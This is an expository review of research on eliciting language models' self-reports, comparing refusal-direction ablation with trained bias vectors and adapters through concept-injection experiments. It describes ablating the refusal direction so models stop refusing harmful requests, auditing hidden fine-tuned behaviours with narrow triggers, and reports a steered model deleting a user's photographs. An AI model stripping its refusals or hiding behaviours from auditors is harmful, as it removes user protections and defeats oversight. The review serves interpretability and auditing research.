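# Training language models to report their own behaviour, compared with ablating refusal

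## Directions, ablation, bias vectors and adapters

A language model's self-report is its answer to a question about itself, such as what it learned in training or what is going on inside it as it answers. Developers and their customers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can leave behaviours that nobody intended or that somebody hid on purpose. For example, a model may give harmful advice only when a prompt touches on one topic. Auditors, who check models for unwanted behaviour, cannot try every prompt, so it would be far quicker to ask the model.

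Models answer such questions badly. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) report that a fine-tuned model tends to answer a general question about itself with a stock claim from its earlier character training, such as "I am helpful and harmless". Other answers describe behaviours that the model does not have. Kutsyk and Zieliński consider these inventions more damaging than the uninformative stock claims, because a confident false answer leads auditors to pursue the wrong hypothesis.

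Researchers have used two methods to get models to report their own behaviour accurately more often. One removes a component of the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that is tied to refusing requests. The other trains a small addition to the model to elicit these reports.

### Learned behaviours and current internal states

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "trait introspection", in which a model reports on behaviours it learned in training, from "state introspection", in which it reports on whatever is active inside it when it is asked.

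The best-known example of the first kind is in *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), where Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code without training them to describe it. The models could then state that the code they wrote was insecure. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), an Anthropic Fellows Program study of self-report in open models, cites this result as a case of a model stating a policy that its training data only implied. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues reused the insecure-code setting. They asked the model, for instance, to say in one word whether it writes secure or insecure code, and to rate the security of its code from 0 to 100.

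These questions name the property at issue, which makes them easier than the vaguer ones an auditor would have to ask without already suspecting the code. Kutsyk and Zieliński also cite later work in which this untrained ability weakened severely when the behaviour appeared only in response to a narrow trigger, such as a rare string in the prompt.

Reports on current states need a different test. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) requires such a report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes. A model may correctly call itself a transformer because it learned the phrase in training, but it would give the same answer whatever was happening inside it. Lindsey therefore used concept injection, putting a known concept into the model's activations and then asking the model whether it noticed anything.

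The experimenter knows the right answer in both cases, from the fine-tuning data for a learned behaviour and from having injected the state for an internal one. Success at reporting one may not carry over to the other, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* leaves open whether better reports of injected concepts predict reliable reports about matters such as deception. This complicates comparing ablation with introspection adapters, because the main ablation experiments concern injected states, while the adapters, which Shenoy and colleagues train across many fine-tuned models, concern learned behaviours.

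### The residual stream and steering vectors

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, keeping a running vector of numbers for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. If e is the token's starting vector and o₁, o₂ and so on are what the successive layers add, then after layer L the stream holds

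h = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_L

Gemma 3 27B, the open Google model used for most of the experiments in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, has 62 layers, and h has 5,376 entries. Anything added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a change at one layer can affect every later layer.

The individual entries of h need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, would not change the model's behaviour. According to a widely held hypothesis, the model instead represents each property along a direction, which is a line in this space. Adding to the activations along that direction strengthens the property in the model's output, and subtracting weakens it.

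A steering vector is a vector that researchers add for this purpose. To make one for "bread", *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* recorded h at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average h for 100 unrelated nouns. The difference, v, represents what is particular to bread. The paper then added v to the stream at a chosen strength α, so that h became h + αv.

Across the 500 concepts, the average cosine between two such vectors was 0.03, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But the standard deviation was 0.28, so some pairs overlap considerably. Pushing on one concept or removing it can therefore disturb others.

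### Three operations

Let h be the residual stream at one token, r a direction to remove, b a trained vector, and W a weight matrix, the grid of numbers by which a layer multiplies its input x. The three interventions are then:

- Ablation: h becomes h − (h·r / r·r) r
- Bias vector: h becomes h + b
- LoRA adapter: W becomes W + BA

The dot product h·r multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. Dividing it by r·r gives the amount of r in h, and ablation subtracts that amount of r from h.

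In two dimensions, if r = (1, 1) and h = (3, 1), then h·r = 4 and r·r = 2, so h contains 2 units of r. Ablation subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1), which is at right angles to r. A second state, h = (5, 3), contains 4 units of r, so ablation subtracts (4, 4) and also leaves (1, −1). The two states differed only in how much of r they contained, so after ablation a layer that reads this vector receives the same input from both. A state that contains no r, such as (2, −2), is unchanged.

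Unlike ablation, adding a bias vector moves every state by the same amount, so it preserves the differences between states. With b = (1, −2), the state (3, 1) becomes (4, −1) and the state (5, 3) becomes (6, 1). The difference between them is (2, 2) before and after. Later layers may still respond to the shifted states in quite different ways.

A bias vector b uses the same arithmetic as a steering vector, but training adjusts b until the model gives the wanted answers, and b then stays in place for every input.

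*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the third operation, low-rank adaptation. This method freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A. If W is m × n, then B is m × k and A is k × n, where k is the rank. The layer's output changes from Wx to Wx + BAx, usually with a constant scaling factor on the second term. At rank 1, B is a single column and Ax is a single number, so the adapter adds a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the input. Shenoy and colleagues therefore describe a rank-1 adapter as a bias that changes from token to token. Higher ranks add more such vectors, each multiplied by its own input-dependent number.

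B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the unmodified model. After training, an engineer can merge BA into W and later subtract it to recover the original weights.

The trained methods differ greatly in how many numbers they train. Retraining all of W changes mn numbers, whereas an adapter trains k(m + n). The table gives the counts for a square matrix as wide as Gemma 3 27B's residual stream.

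| What training changes | Numbers trained |
|---|---|
| Bias vector at one layer | 5,376 |
| Rank-1 adapter on one matrix | 10,752 |
| Rank-64 adapter on one matrix | 688,128 |
| The whole matrix | 28,901,376 |

The bias vector has about one number for every five million in the model. Adapters are usually attached to many matrices at once. Kutsyk and Zieliński, for example, attach a rank-64 adapter to 217 matrices in a 14-billion-parameter model, seven in each of 31 layers. If each matrix had the size assumed in the table, the adapter would hold about 149 million numbers, nearly 28,000 times as many as the bias vector. Full retraining changes far more numbers than that. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file needed for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank-4 adapters on two kinds of attention matrix.

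Ablation trains no weights. The experimenter computes the direction r from measured activations and chooses only how strongly to remove it. This matters more for the comparison than parameter counts do, because a bias vector or an adapter learns from examples of correct reports. A better score afterwards could mean that training drew out knowledge the model already had (elicitation) or that it taught the model something new. Ablation supplies no such examples, so the second explanation is harder to defend. Among the trained methods, those that add fewer parameters have less capacity to learn something new.

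### Why refusal came under suspicion

Developers make a chat model in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, it learns to act as an assistant. It first learns to imitate sample dialogues (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Then it commonly learns to favour better answers over worse ones, for example through direct preference optimization (DPO). Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests during post-training, and they seem to learn to deny having an inner life then too.

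*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced the origin of the denials in OLMo 2, a model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. Stock phrases of denial were almost absent from the pretraining text but frequent in the much smaller set of post-training dialogues. SFT made first-person AI language the model's default, and preference training then suppressed the remaining affirmations. Šekrst measured only small models, of 1.4 billion parameters or fewer, but the behaviour is widespread. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) measured such denials in 115 models and attributed them to training.

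Lindsey found a more direct hint while testing Anthropic's Claude models. Some older models tended to decline introspective exercises, and variants that Anthropic had post-trained to avoid refusals did better. Lindsey suggested that a "refusal impulse" might sometimes mask a working ability to introspect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* proposes a testable version of this idea, in which refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts and the denial blocks true reports of injected thoughts. If so, removing the refusal direction should make those true reports more frequent.

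Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in the residual stream largely governs whether a chat model refuses. Ablating that direction stops the model from refusing most harmful requests while preserving its general abilities. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding refusal directions generally made models refuse prompts they would otherwise have accepted, though the size of the effect varied widely between model families.

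In the same experiments, refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds had partly separate directions, which complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. Steering along either direction changed the reason the model gave. It is unclear which group "I have no thoughts" would belong to, because it reads like an admission of a limit but comes from much the same training as the safety refusals.

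That shared origin suggests a link, but two habits can come from the same training and still rely on different mechanisms. Šekrst reports somewhat closer evidence from Kim and colleagues (2026), who found that removing a safety direction changes how far models attribute minds to themselves. This changes what models claim, but may or may not make their claims more accurate. Šekrst argues that trained denials and trained affirmations are equally poor evidence, because both reflect the training mixture and neither has been shown to depend on the model's state. Ablation might simply replace reflexive denials with reflexive affirmations. Similarly, some of Lindsey's refusal-averse variants often claimed to detect an injected thought when there was none. An experiment on ablation therefore has to include trials without an injection and count the false positives.

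### Safety cost

Refusals also protect people, so an intervention that improves self-reports may make a model less safe by reducing its refusals of harmful requests or weakening other properties that overseers rely on. The reduction in refusals can be measured by giving the model the same harmful requests before and after the change and subtracting the second refusal rate from the first. A hypothetical fall from 95 to 60 percent would be a reduction of 35 percentage points. The other properties are a more open-ended category, which includes a model's resistance to making things up when a prompt invites it to. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* recommends checking for both kinds of harm whenever a method boosts introspection, using refusal tests on harmful instructions and control questions about unusual claims.

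Ablating the refusal direction directly reduces refusals. The formula for a bias vector or an adapter neither implies nor rules out such a reduction, so it has to be measured. How much a reduction in refusals matters also depends on who uses the altered model. An auditor can apply any of the three changes to a private copy, question it, and discard it. A developer who wanted better self-reports in everyday use would have to release the altered model, and its users would lose whatever protection the change had removed.

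## What unmodified models report when a concept is injected

Whether ablation or training improves self-reports depends on how well the unmodified model did. For reports of internal states, researchers measure this baseline by concept injection. The result varies with the layer, the injection strength, the wording of the question and the definition of success.

### One trial

The experimenter makes a steering vector for a word such as "bread", using the subtraction described earlier. The experimenter then tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials, and asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" In Lindsey's version, the experimenter adds the vector at one layer from just before the words "Trial 1" until the end of the model's answer. Control trials use the same prompt without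 the vector.

Another language model grades the answers. In Lindsey's experiments, an answer passed only if it was coherent, claimed a detection, named the right concept, and made the claim before naming the concept. The order matters because a strongly steered model starts talking about the concept even if it hasn't detected the injection. One Claude model denied any injection, mentioned its "typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself. By then it could have inferred the injection from its own words.

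Lindsey also requires the report to come from an internal representation of the state as a thought, not just from a tendency to say the word. No injection trial shows this directly. Asking the model whether it notices anything provides partial evidence, since a tendency to say "bread" does not by itself produce a "yes".

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* scores the trials with four rates:

- Detection rate: the share of injection trials in which the model says it notices an injected thought.
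- False positive rate: the share of control trials in which it says so.
- Introspection rate: the share of injection trials in which it says so and also names the right concept.
- Forced identification rate: the share of injection trials in which it names the right concept after the experimenter has written "Yes, I detect an injected thought" at the start of its answer.

Suppose a model reports an injected thought in 30 of 100 injection trials, names the right concept in 12 of those 30, and reports an injected thought in 2 of 100 control trials. Its detection rate is 30 percent, its introspection rate is 12 percent and its false positive rate is 2 percent. A model that always said "yes" would have a detection rate and a false positive rate of 100 percent, so a detection rate is evidence of detection only when it exceeds the false positive rate.

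Detection depends heavily on the strength of the injection. With injections at layer 37, unmodified Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8 percent of them at strength 2 and about 39 percent at strength 4. A gain measured from the lower figure can therefore look much larger.

### Claude models

Lindsey tested nine Claude models with 50 randomly chosen words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine, passed on about 20 percent of injection trials. The production models gave no false positives in 100 control trials. The 20 percent is a best case, because Lindsey tried many layers and strengths and reported the most successful combination, which used a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

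Weaker injections usually led to a denial, though the concept sometimes showed in its wording. With "oceans" injected, one model reported no thought but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". At high strengths, the models strayed from the question and wrote about the concept as if it were in front of them, or produced garbled text. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" were detected most often. Random vectors were detected much less often, in only 9 of 100 trials even at a length matching a concept vector at strength 8.

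A model might claim a detection only because doing so lets it talk about the concept. Lindsey therefore gave the model another opening by telling it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18 percent of injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* ran the same test on Gemma 3 27B and on Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model from Alibaba, and added a version that penalised any mention of a concept. Both models kept moderate detection rates with no false positives. But when the prompt asked only whether anything was unusual, without mentioning injection, both detected fewer injections and gave more false positives.

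### Larger and smaller open models

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran the largest replication, with 821 concepts in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the injection layer, Qwen detected between 3.6 and 53.9 percent of injections and Llama between 4.3 and 31.7 percent. These percentages exclude answers the grader classed as garbled or off-topic. Neither model gave a false positive, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama 50. Zero false positives in 30 trials is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of almost 10 percent.

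The models were much worse at identifying the injected concept than at detecting an injection. Correct identifications never exceeded 14 percent at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 percent of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent. Qwen also gives "apple" a 97 percent probability when someone simply asks it to name a word. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words rather than words related to the injected concept, which suggests that detecting an injection doesn't give a model access to its content.

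Lederman and Mahowald then showed that detection and identification can change independently. In one experiment they put the concept's name into the conversation before the question, which raised correct identifications by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detections by at most 11.4. In another they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Detection barely changed, but for injections in the later layers the model mentioned the concept far less often while answering. Correct guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones, after about 43 words compared with about 12 for injections at layer 35.

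These results suggest that the models detect something unusual, and that the steering vector then pushes them towards the word for the injected concept as they write. The introspection rate therefore combines the model's report with an effect of the steering. The detection rate, compared with the false positive rate, is a cleaner measure of whether the model detected anything.

Smaller models may not detect even that much. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and compared their answers after an intervention with their answers after a sham in which nothing changed. The probability that a real intervention drew a stronger report than a sham was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, recognised the intervention with 95.8 percent accuracy in one model and 75 percent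 in another, so the activations contained information that did not reach the answers. Ferrara also changed single attention heads and other components, which makes this test broader than injecting words, and perhaps harder.

### Does injection just push models towards "yes"?

If an injection makes "yes" a more likely answer to any question, a model will seem to detect injections even if it has no access to its own state. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". The injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to these questions more often.

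Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, repeated the check on Llama 3.1 8B with a finer measure. A model scores each candidate word before choosing one, and the gap between the scores, or logits, for "yes" and "no" shows how strongly the model favours one answer. Without an injection, the gap on the detection question was −3.96, which strongly favours "no". The strongest injection at the first layer moved the gap by 3.19 towards "yes". But the same injection moved the gap by 3.22 on ordinary questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. The apparent detection in this model was therefore entirely a general shift towards "yes".

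A control that counts only the answers a model gives can miss such a drift. If the logit gap between "yes" and "no" starts at −10, a shift of 3 raises the probability of "yes" from about 0.005 to 0.09 percent, too small a change to notice in the answers. If the gap starts at −1.5, the same shift raises the probability from 18 to 82 percent. *Introspection or entropy?*, a replication on 14 open models, makes this point against Lindsey's control. It compared logit shifts on the detection question with those on factual questions and found an average difference close to zero. The difference varied widely between models, from +4.14 for a small Qwen model to −2.83 for a larger one.

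The same work proposes a different explanation for the drift, which is that injection makes models less sure of whatever they were about to say. Answers that were a firm "no" move towards "yes", and answers that were a firm "yes", such as to whether the Earth is round, often move towards "no". Models normally answer the detection question with a firm "no", so any disturbance would look like a detection.

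Neither account explains all the results. Hahami and colleagues also injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B which one it was. The model was right up to 88 percent of the time, where guessing would give 10 percent. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83 percent accuracy. A general lean towards "yes" cannot explain these results, because both tasks required choosing between sentences. In both tasks, accuracy fell to chance when the vector was injected after the first few layers.

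Lederman and Mahowald found that the larger models' answers drifted little on plain factual questions but considerably on questions that resembled the detection prompt. At layer 30, strongly steered Qwen agreed 29 percent of the time that a researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and 16.3 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer, it still reported injected thoughts in itself more often than it agreed with either claim. At many other layers, however, it reported injections in another model as readily as in itself, so the detection rates there are hard to trust.

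In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a separate difficulty, which is that a model could correctly detect something unusual without detecting that its activations had been changed. To test this, they added trials that left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the ordinary test, often called these trials injections too. Both models still could not distinguish the two cases when given a third option for manipulation through the prompt, and neither could Gemma 3 27B. These models seem to be responding to irregularity in general.

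### Gates and evidence carriers

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* answers the yes-bias objection by examining the internals of Gemma 3 27B. The model detected some concepts much more easily than others, and 242 of the 500 had detection rates of at least 32 percent. The simplest explanation would be that the vectors for those 242 happen to point partly along a direction that promotes "yes".

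If a single direction w drove the answer, injecting the difference between two concept vectors, A − B, would change the push towards "yes" by w·(A − B), and injecting B − A would change it by the same amount in the opposite direction. At most one of the two could then trigger detection. But both did in 23.3 percent of 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, and in 3.2 percent of pairs of poorly detected ones. Lindsey had similarly found that the negatives of concept vectors worked about as well as the originals in Claude.

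In a second test, the researchers swapped parts of the vectors. They found the direction that best separated the average easy concept from the average hard one, then replaced each easy concept's component along that direction with a hard concept's. Detection fell from 66.1 to 39.0 percent. When they kept that component and swapped the rest of the vector instead, detection fell to 44.4 percent. Both parts therefore matter about equally, which a single "yes" direction cannot explain.

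The researchers then traced how the model reaches its answer. They broke the computation into many small features, each of which responds to some pattern in the activations, and found two groups that matter:

1. Evidence carriers are most common just after the injection layer. Each becomes more active as the injection grows along its own preferred direction. There are hundreds of thousands of them, some tied to a topic such as geology, and no small subset is essential.
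2. Gates come later, from layer 45 on. They push the answer towards "no", are most active when there is no injection, and grow quieter as a vector gets stronger in either direction.

An injected concept activates some evidence carriers, which suppress the gates, and the model stops defaulting to "no". The researchers tested each step. When they reset the top-ranked gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the gates' activity from an injection trial into a control trial, the model reported a thought up to 25.1 percent of the time. Silencing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. By contrast, resetting the 200 features that most promote "yes" made no meaningful difference.

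This is good evidence against a direct push towards "yes", but weaker evidence against the idea that injection loosens any firm answer, because a circuit that releases a default "no" when something disturbs it would look much the same. *Introspection or entropy?* found that injection also moved a Gemma model of this size towards "no" on questions with an obvious "yes". Quieter gates cannot explain that shift, because the gates promote "no", so a more general loosening probably operates alongside them. A sharper test would be whether injection quietens the gates on plain factual questions. Anything that weakens a default "no" could raise the detection rate, so gains from ablation or training need factual controls as well as trials without an injection. Ablating the refusal direction leaves the gates intact, while the trained bias vector suppresses the main gate.

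### The ability appears with preference training

Gemma's base version, which has had no post-training, claimed to detect an injected thought in 42.3 percent of control trials and about 40 percent of injection trials, so its answers did not indicate whether a concept had been injected. The gates' characteristic response was also much weaker in the base version.

To find when in training this changes, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested the published intermediate versions of OLMo 3.1 32B. After SFT, the model still had a high false positive rate and did worse than chance. DPO was the first stage at which false positives fell to about zero while some true detections remained. To find which part of DPO was responsible, the researchers trained their own LoRA adapters on the SFT version, using 5,000 preference pairs. The middle column below shows the detection rate minus the false positive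 rate, so a negative number means the model claimed to detect a thought more often when none had been injected.

| Version of OLMo 3.1 32B | Detection minus false positives (points) | Introspection rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Official SFT version | −11.5 | 1.7 |
| Official DPO version | +9.8 | 3.5 |
| SFT version + DPO | +14.4 | 7.0 |
| SFT version + more SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6 |
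| SFT version + DPO on shuffled pairs | +0.6 | 3.6 |
| SFT version + DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 | 1.0 |

Training the model to favour the preferred answers over the rejected ones helped, but training it to imitate the preferred answers did not. The topic of the pairs hardly mattered. Leaving out any one subject area did not remove the effect, and training on any single area produced at least some of it.

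In the right-hand column, the model with more SFT has a higher introspection rate than the official DPO version, 4.6 against 3.5 percent, but it fails because it also claims thoughts when there are none. DPO contributes largely by making the model reliably answer "no" on control trials, and without that a "yes" is uninformative. Preference training also suppressed affirmations of an inner life in Šekrst's study, so it may both hide true reports and make the remaining ones informative. A method that only removes denials therefore risks bringing the false positives back.

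### Better reports from a better prompt

Some of the missing reports can be recovered without changing the model. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model, while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They removed the vector before asking about the injection, so the model had to rely on what remained in its stored record of the earlier text. They measured the probability of "yes" directly instead of sampling answers.

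With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. Another version of the prompt added a document that explained how a transformer can draw on its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 percent after an injection, but only to 0.8 percent without one. Filler text of the same length had little effect with this question.

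Injection barely changed the answers to obvious factual questions, although a large shift in logits hardly changes a probability that is already near 0 or 1. Answers to questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 percentage points, and under some prompts they moved more than answers to the question about injection. The document may have made the model easier to sway as well as better informed. A separate test suggests that the model could identify some injected concepts. When asked to pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine, under the best prompt, it chose "programming" correctly 99.9 percent of the time and "death" 89 percent, but it never picked "cats" or "bread".

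Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also read off the answer the model would have given at each layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100 percent around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar late drop in their much larger models. Something near the output seems to suppress the report. Refusal training is one possible cause, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test what causes the drop.

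No single prompt works for every model. Adding the document raised accuracy, averaged over injection and control trials, to 88.6 percent for Qwen2.5-72B but lowered it from 75.2 to 37.9 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, which is worse than guessing. Even the programming model reached 68 percent without the document when asked a vaguer question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". A model may be able to answer that question from the concept's effect on it, without detecting an intervention. Changing the prompt neither removes refusals nor trains the model on examples, so an intervention that beats only the default question may have achieved no more than better wording would.

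### Injected pain

Nearly all of these experiments inject the idea of a word. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, November 2026) tested something closer to a state that a welfare researcher or an overseer might care about. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had earlier found a direction in open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other unpleasant states. Ferrara added this direction to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B while the models read and answered neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed, offering pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing as answers.

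The injection altered what the models wrote, so the models might have guessed the state from their own words. Ferrara therefore asked the same question about the same text with the vector removed. Across 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and strength, restoring the vector almost never led to a correct report when the text alone had not. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials. When the vector stayed on during the question, at about the strength used in the earlier work, no model named pain more than 1.9 percent of the time.

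The injected state was still present where the answer begins, and a probe at that point distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100 percent accuracy. The state also affected what the models did. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 percent of trials under the pain direction, compared with 16 to 29 percent under the sadness direction.

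Removing trained denials did not fix the reports. Tagliabue and colleagues had released an adapter that stops Qwen2.5-7B from saying that it has no feelings. With this adapter and a prompt modelled on Lindsey's, the model reported "a pattern with no emotional character" in at least 90 percent of trials, whether or not anything had been injected, and never named pain. Training on the reports worked better. An adapter trained on 80 tasks named the right state on all 40 new tasks. But when Ferrara trained such an adapter on six directions and tested it on five others, it named the new directions correctly at most 6 percent of the time under the wording used in training, and in Qwen it called sadness pain every time.

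Two of the three models are small, and similar models failed to report any kind of intervention in Ferrara's August study, so some of the failure to report pain reflects a general inability to report. The content of the state seems to matter too. In Qwen2.5-7B, injected joy, calm and topics such as the ocean slightly raised the probability of their own labels, but pain and sadness did not. Qwen2.5-32B is a closer test because it is closely related to the programming model that detected injected words after reading the right document. We don't yet know whether a similar document would get it to report pain. Until someone shows that it would, a higher detection rate for words like "bread" is little reason to trust a model that reports nothing wrong.

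## Removing the refusal direction to raise detection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested whether refusal training hides true reports by repeating the concept-injection trials on a copy of Gemma 3 27B with its refusal direction ablated. The researchers asked the same question and injected at the same layer, 37, but they recomputed the steering vectors from the altered copy, so the two versions did not receive exactly the same injections. The table gives the results at injection strength 2.

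| Measure | Unmodified (%) | Ablated (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 10.8 | 63.8 | +53.0 |
| Introspection rate | 4.6 | 24.1 | +19.5 |
| False positive rate | 0.0 | 7.3 | +7.3 |

The paper's abstract gives the gain in detection as "+53%", meaning 53 percentage points. The rate rose almost sixfold from 10.8 percent, whereas a relative increase of 53 percent would have taken it to only 16.5 percent.

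The researchers compared the ablated and unmodified models at strength 2 because the ablated model loses coherence at higher strengths. Most of the paper's other experiments use strength 4, which suits the unmodified model best. The grader counts an incoherent answer as a failure to detect, so a stronger injection would have lowered the ablated model's score even on trials where it had detected the injection.

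The weaker injection also lowers the baseline. At strength 4, the unmodified model detected 38.2 percent of injections, with no false positives. At strength 2, the ablated model's detection rate minus its false positive rate is 56.5 points, which is 45.7 points higher than the unmodified model's at the same strength, but only 18.3 points higher than the unmodified model's at strength 4. The first comparison isolates the effect of ablation, while the second is closer to the gain for an experimenter who can choose the strength. An auditor can't choose the strength of states that arise on their own, so sensitivity to weak signals is still useful.

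Dividing the introspection rate by the detection rate gives the share of detections in which the model also named the right concept. This share was 43 percent before ablation and 38 percent after, so the additional detections were nearly as well informed as the original ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Lederman and Mahowald showed that the injection itself pushes a model towards the concept's name. A model that said "yes" for an unrelated reason could therefore still produce the right word.

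False positives matter more when injections are rarer. When half of the trials contain an injection, about one in ten of the ablated model's "yes" answers is false. If only one trial in a hundred contained an injection, more than nine in ten of its "yes" answers would be false.

### Better detection or a lower bar for "yes"

The ablated model might detect more injections because it distinguishes them better from control trials, or because it needs less evidence before it says "yes". Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) applied it to models' predictions of their own refusals, using two standard measures:

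d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means a stronger bias towards answering "no". In an injection experiment, the hit rate is the detection rate and the false alarm rate is the false positive rate.

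For the ablated model, d′ is about 1.8 and c is about 0.55. Neither has a finite value for the unmodified model, because its observed false positive rate is 0 percent and z of 0 percent is minus infinity. But its true false positive rate may not be zero. If it were 0.12 percent, or about one control trial in 850, its d′ would also be 1.8, and ablation would have lowered c from about 2.1 to 0.55 without changing discrimination. Ablation improved discrimination if the true rate is higher than 0.12 percent and worsened it if the rate is lower. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.12 percent would take more than 2,500 control trials with no false positives.

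The published rates are therefore compatible with a model that detects injections no better than before but says "yes" more readily. That would not count against the researchers' hypothesis, because if the model has learned to deny what it detects, removing the denial should make it say "yes" more readily without changing how well it can tell whether an injection is present. But a general shift towards answering "yes" would produce the same rates.

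A task in which "yes" is not a possible answer would help to distinguish the two explanations. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten labelled positions in the prompt, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three unmodified models of 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right position in 44 to 66 percent of injection trials, on concepts selected because the models located them well. Guessing among the positions would succeed 10 percent of the time. If ablation lets a model make true reports that refusal had suppressed, an ablated model should replace many of its wrong "none" answers with correct positions. If ablation only makes the model more likely to report something, the new answers should be spread roughly at random over the ten positions.

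### Four more models and a random direction

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also tested ablation on Ministral-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo 3.1 32B, and retested Gemma 3 27B in the same way. The tests used 50 concepts, five injection depths and a range of strengths. The researchers estimated detection from the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits instead of grading written answers.

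All five models improved at their best combination of layer and strength, with peak gains in detection minus false positives ranging from 14.6 points in OLMo to 58.2 in Gemma. Gemma peaked at the same layer and strength used in the main experiment, where written answers had given a gain of 45.7 points, so the size of the gain depends noticeably on how it is measured. OLMo peaked at injection strength 8. At strength 2, its average gain across layers was negligible, while Gemma's was 32.9 points.

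These peaks probably overstate the typical effect, because the best result among many combinations is partly due to luck. Each combination had only ten control trials, so one changed answer moves the false positive rate by 10 points, and zero false positives is compatible with a true rate of up to 26 percent. Hahami and colleagues also found that, on the same logit measure, injection shifted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards "yes" on every kind of question.

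As a control, the researchers ablated a random direction, matched in magnitude, in each model. In most combinations, detection minus false positives was then at or below the unmodified model's level. This is evidence that the gain does not come from just any damage making a model less likely to answer "no". The control does not show what the refusal direction contributes. Removing that direction could make a model more agreeable in general, which ablating a random one would not reveal.

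### Does learned denial explain the gain?

The researchers conclude that refusal mechanisms suppress both true and false detections. They found further support for this when they trained models directly against denying internal states.

Some independent evidence supports the premise that post-training ties such denials to refusal. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, compared directions in Llama 3 8B before and after post-training. The angle between the safety direction and the direction for claiming consciousness widened from 94 to 100 degrees, and the angle between the safety direction and the direction for attributing minds to things widened from 100 to 110 degrees. Two directions become more opposed as the angle between them grows past 90 degrees, so post-training did set claims of having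 a mind against safety, but only slightly.

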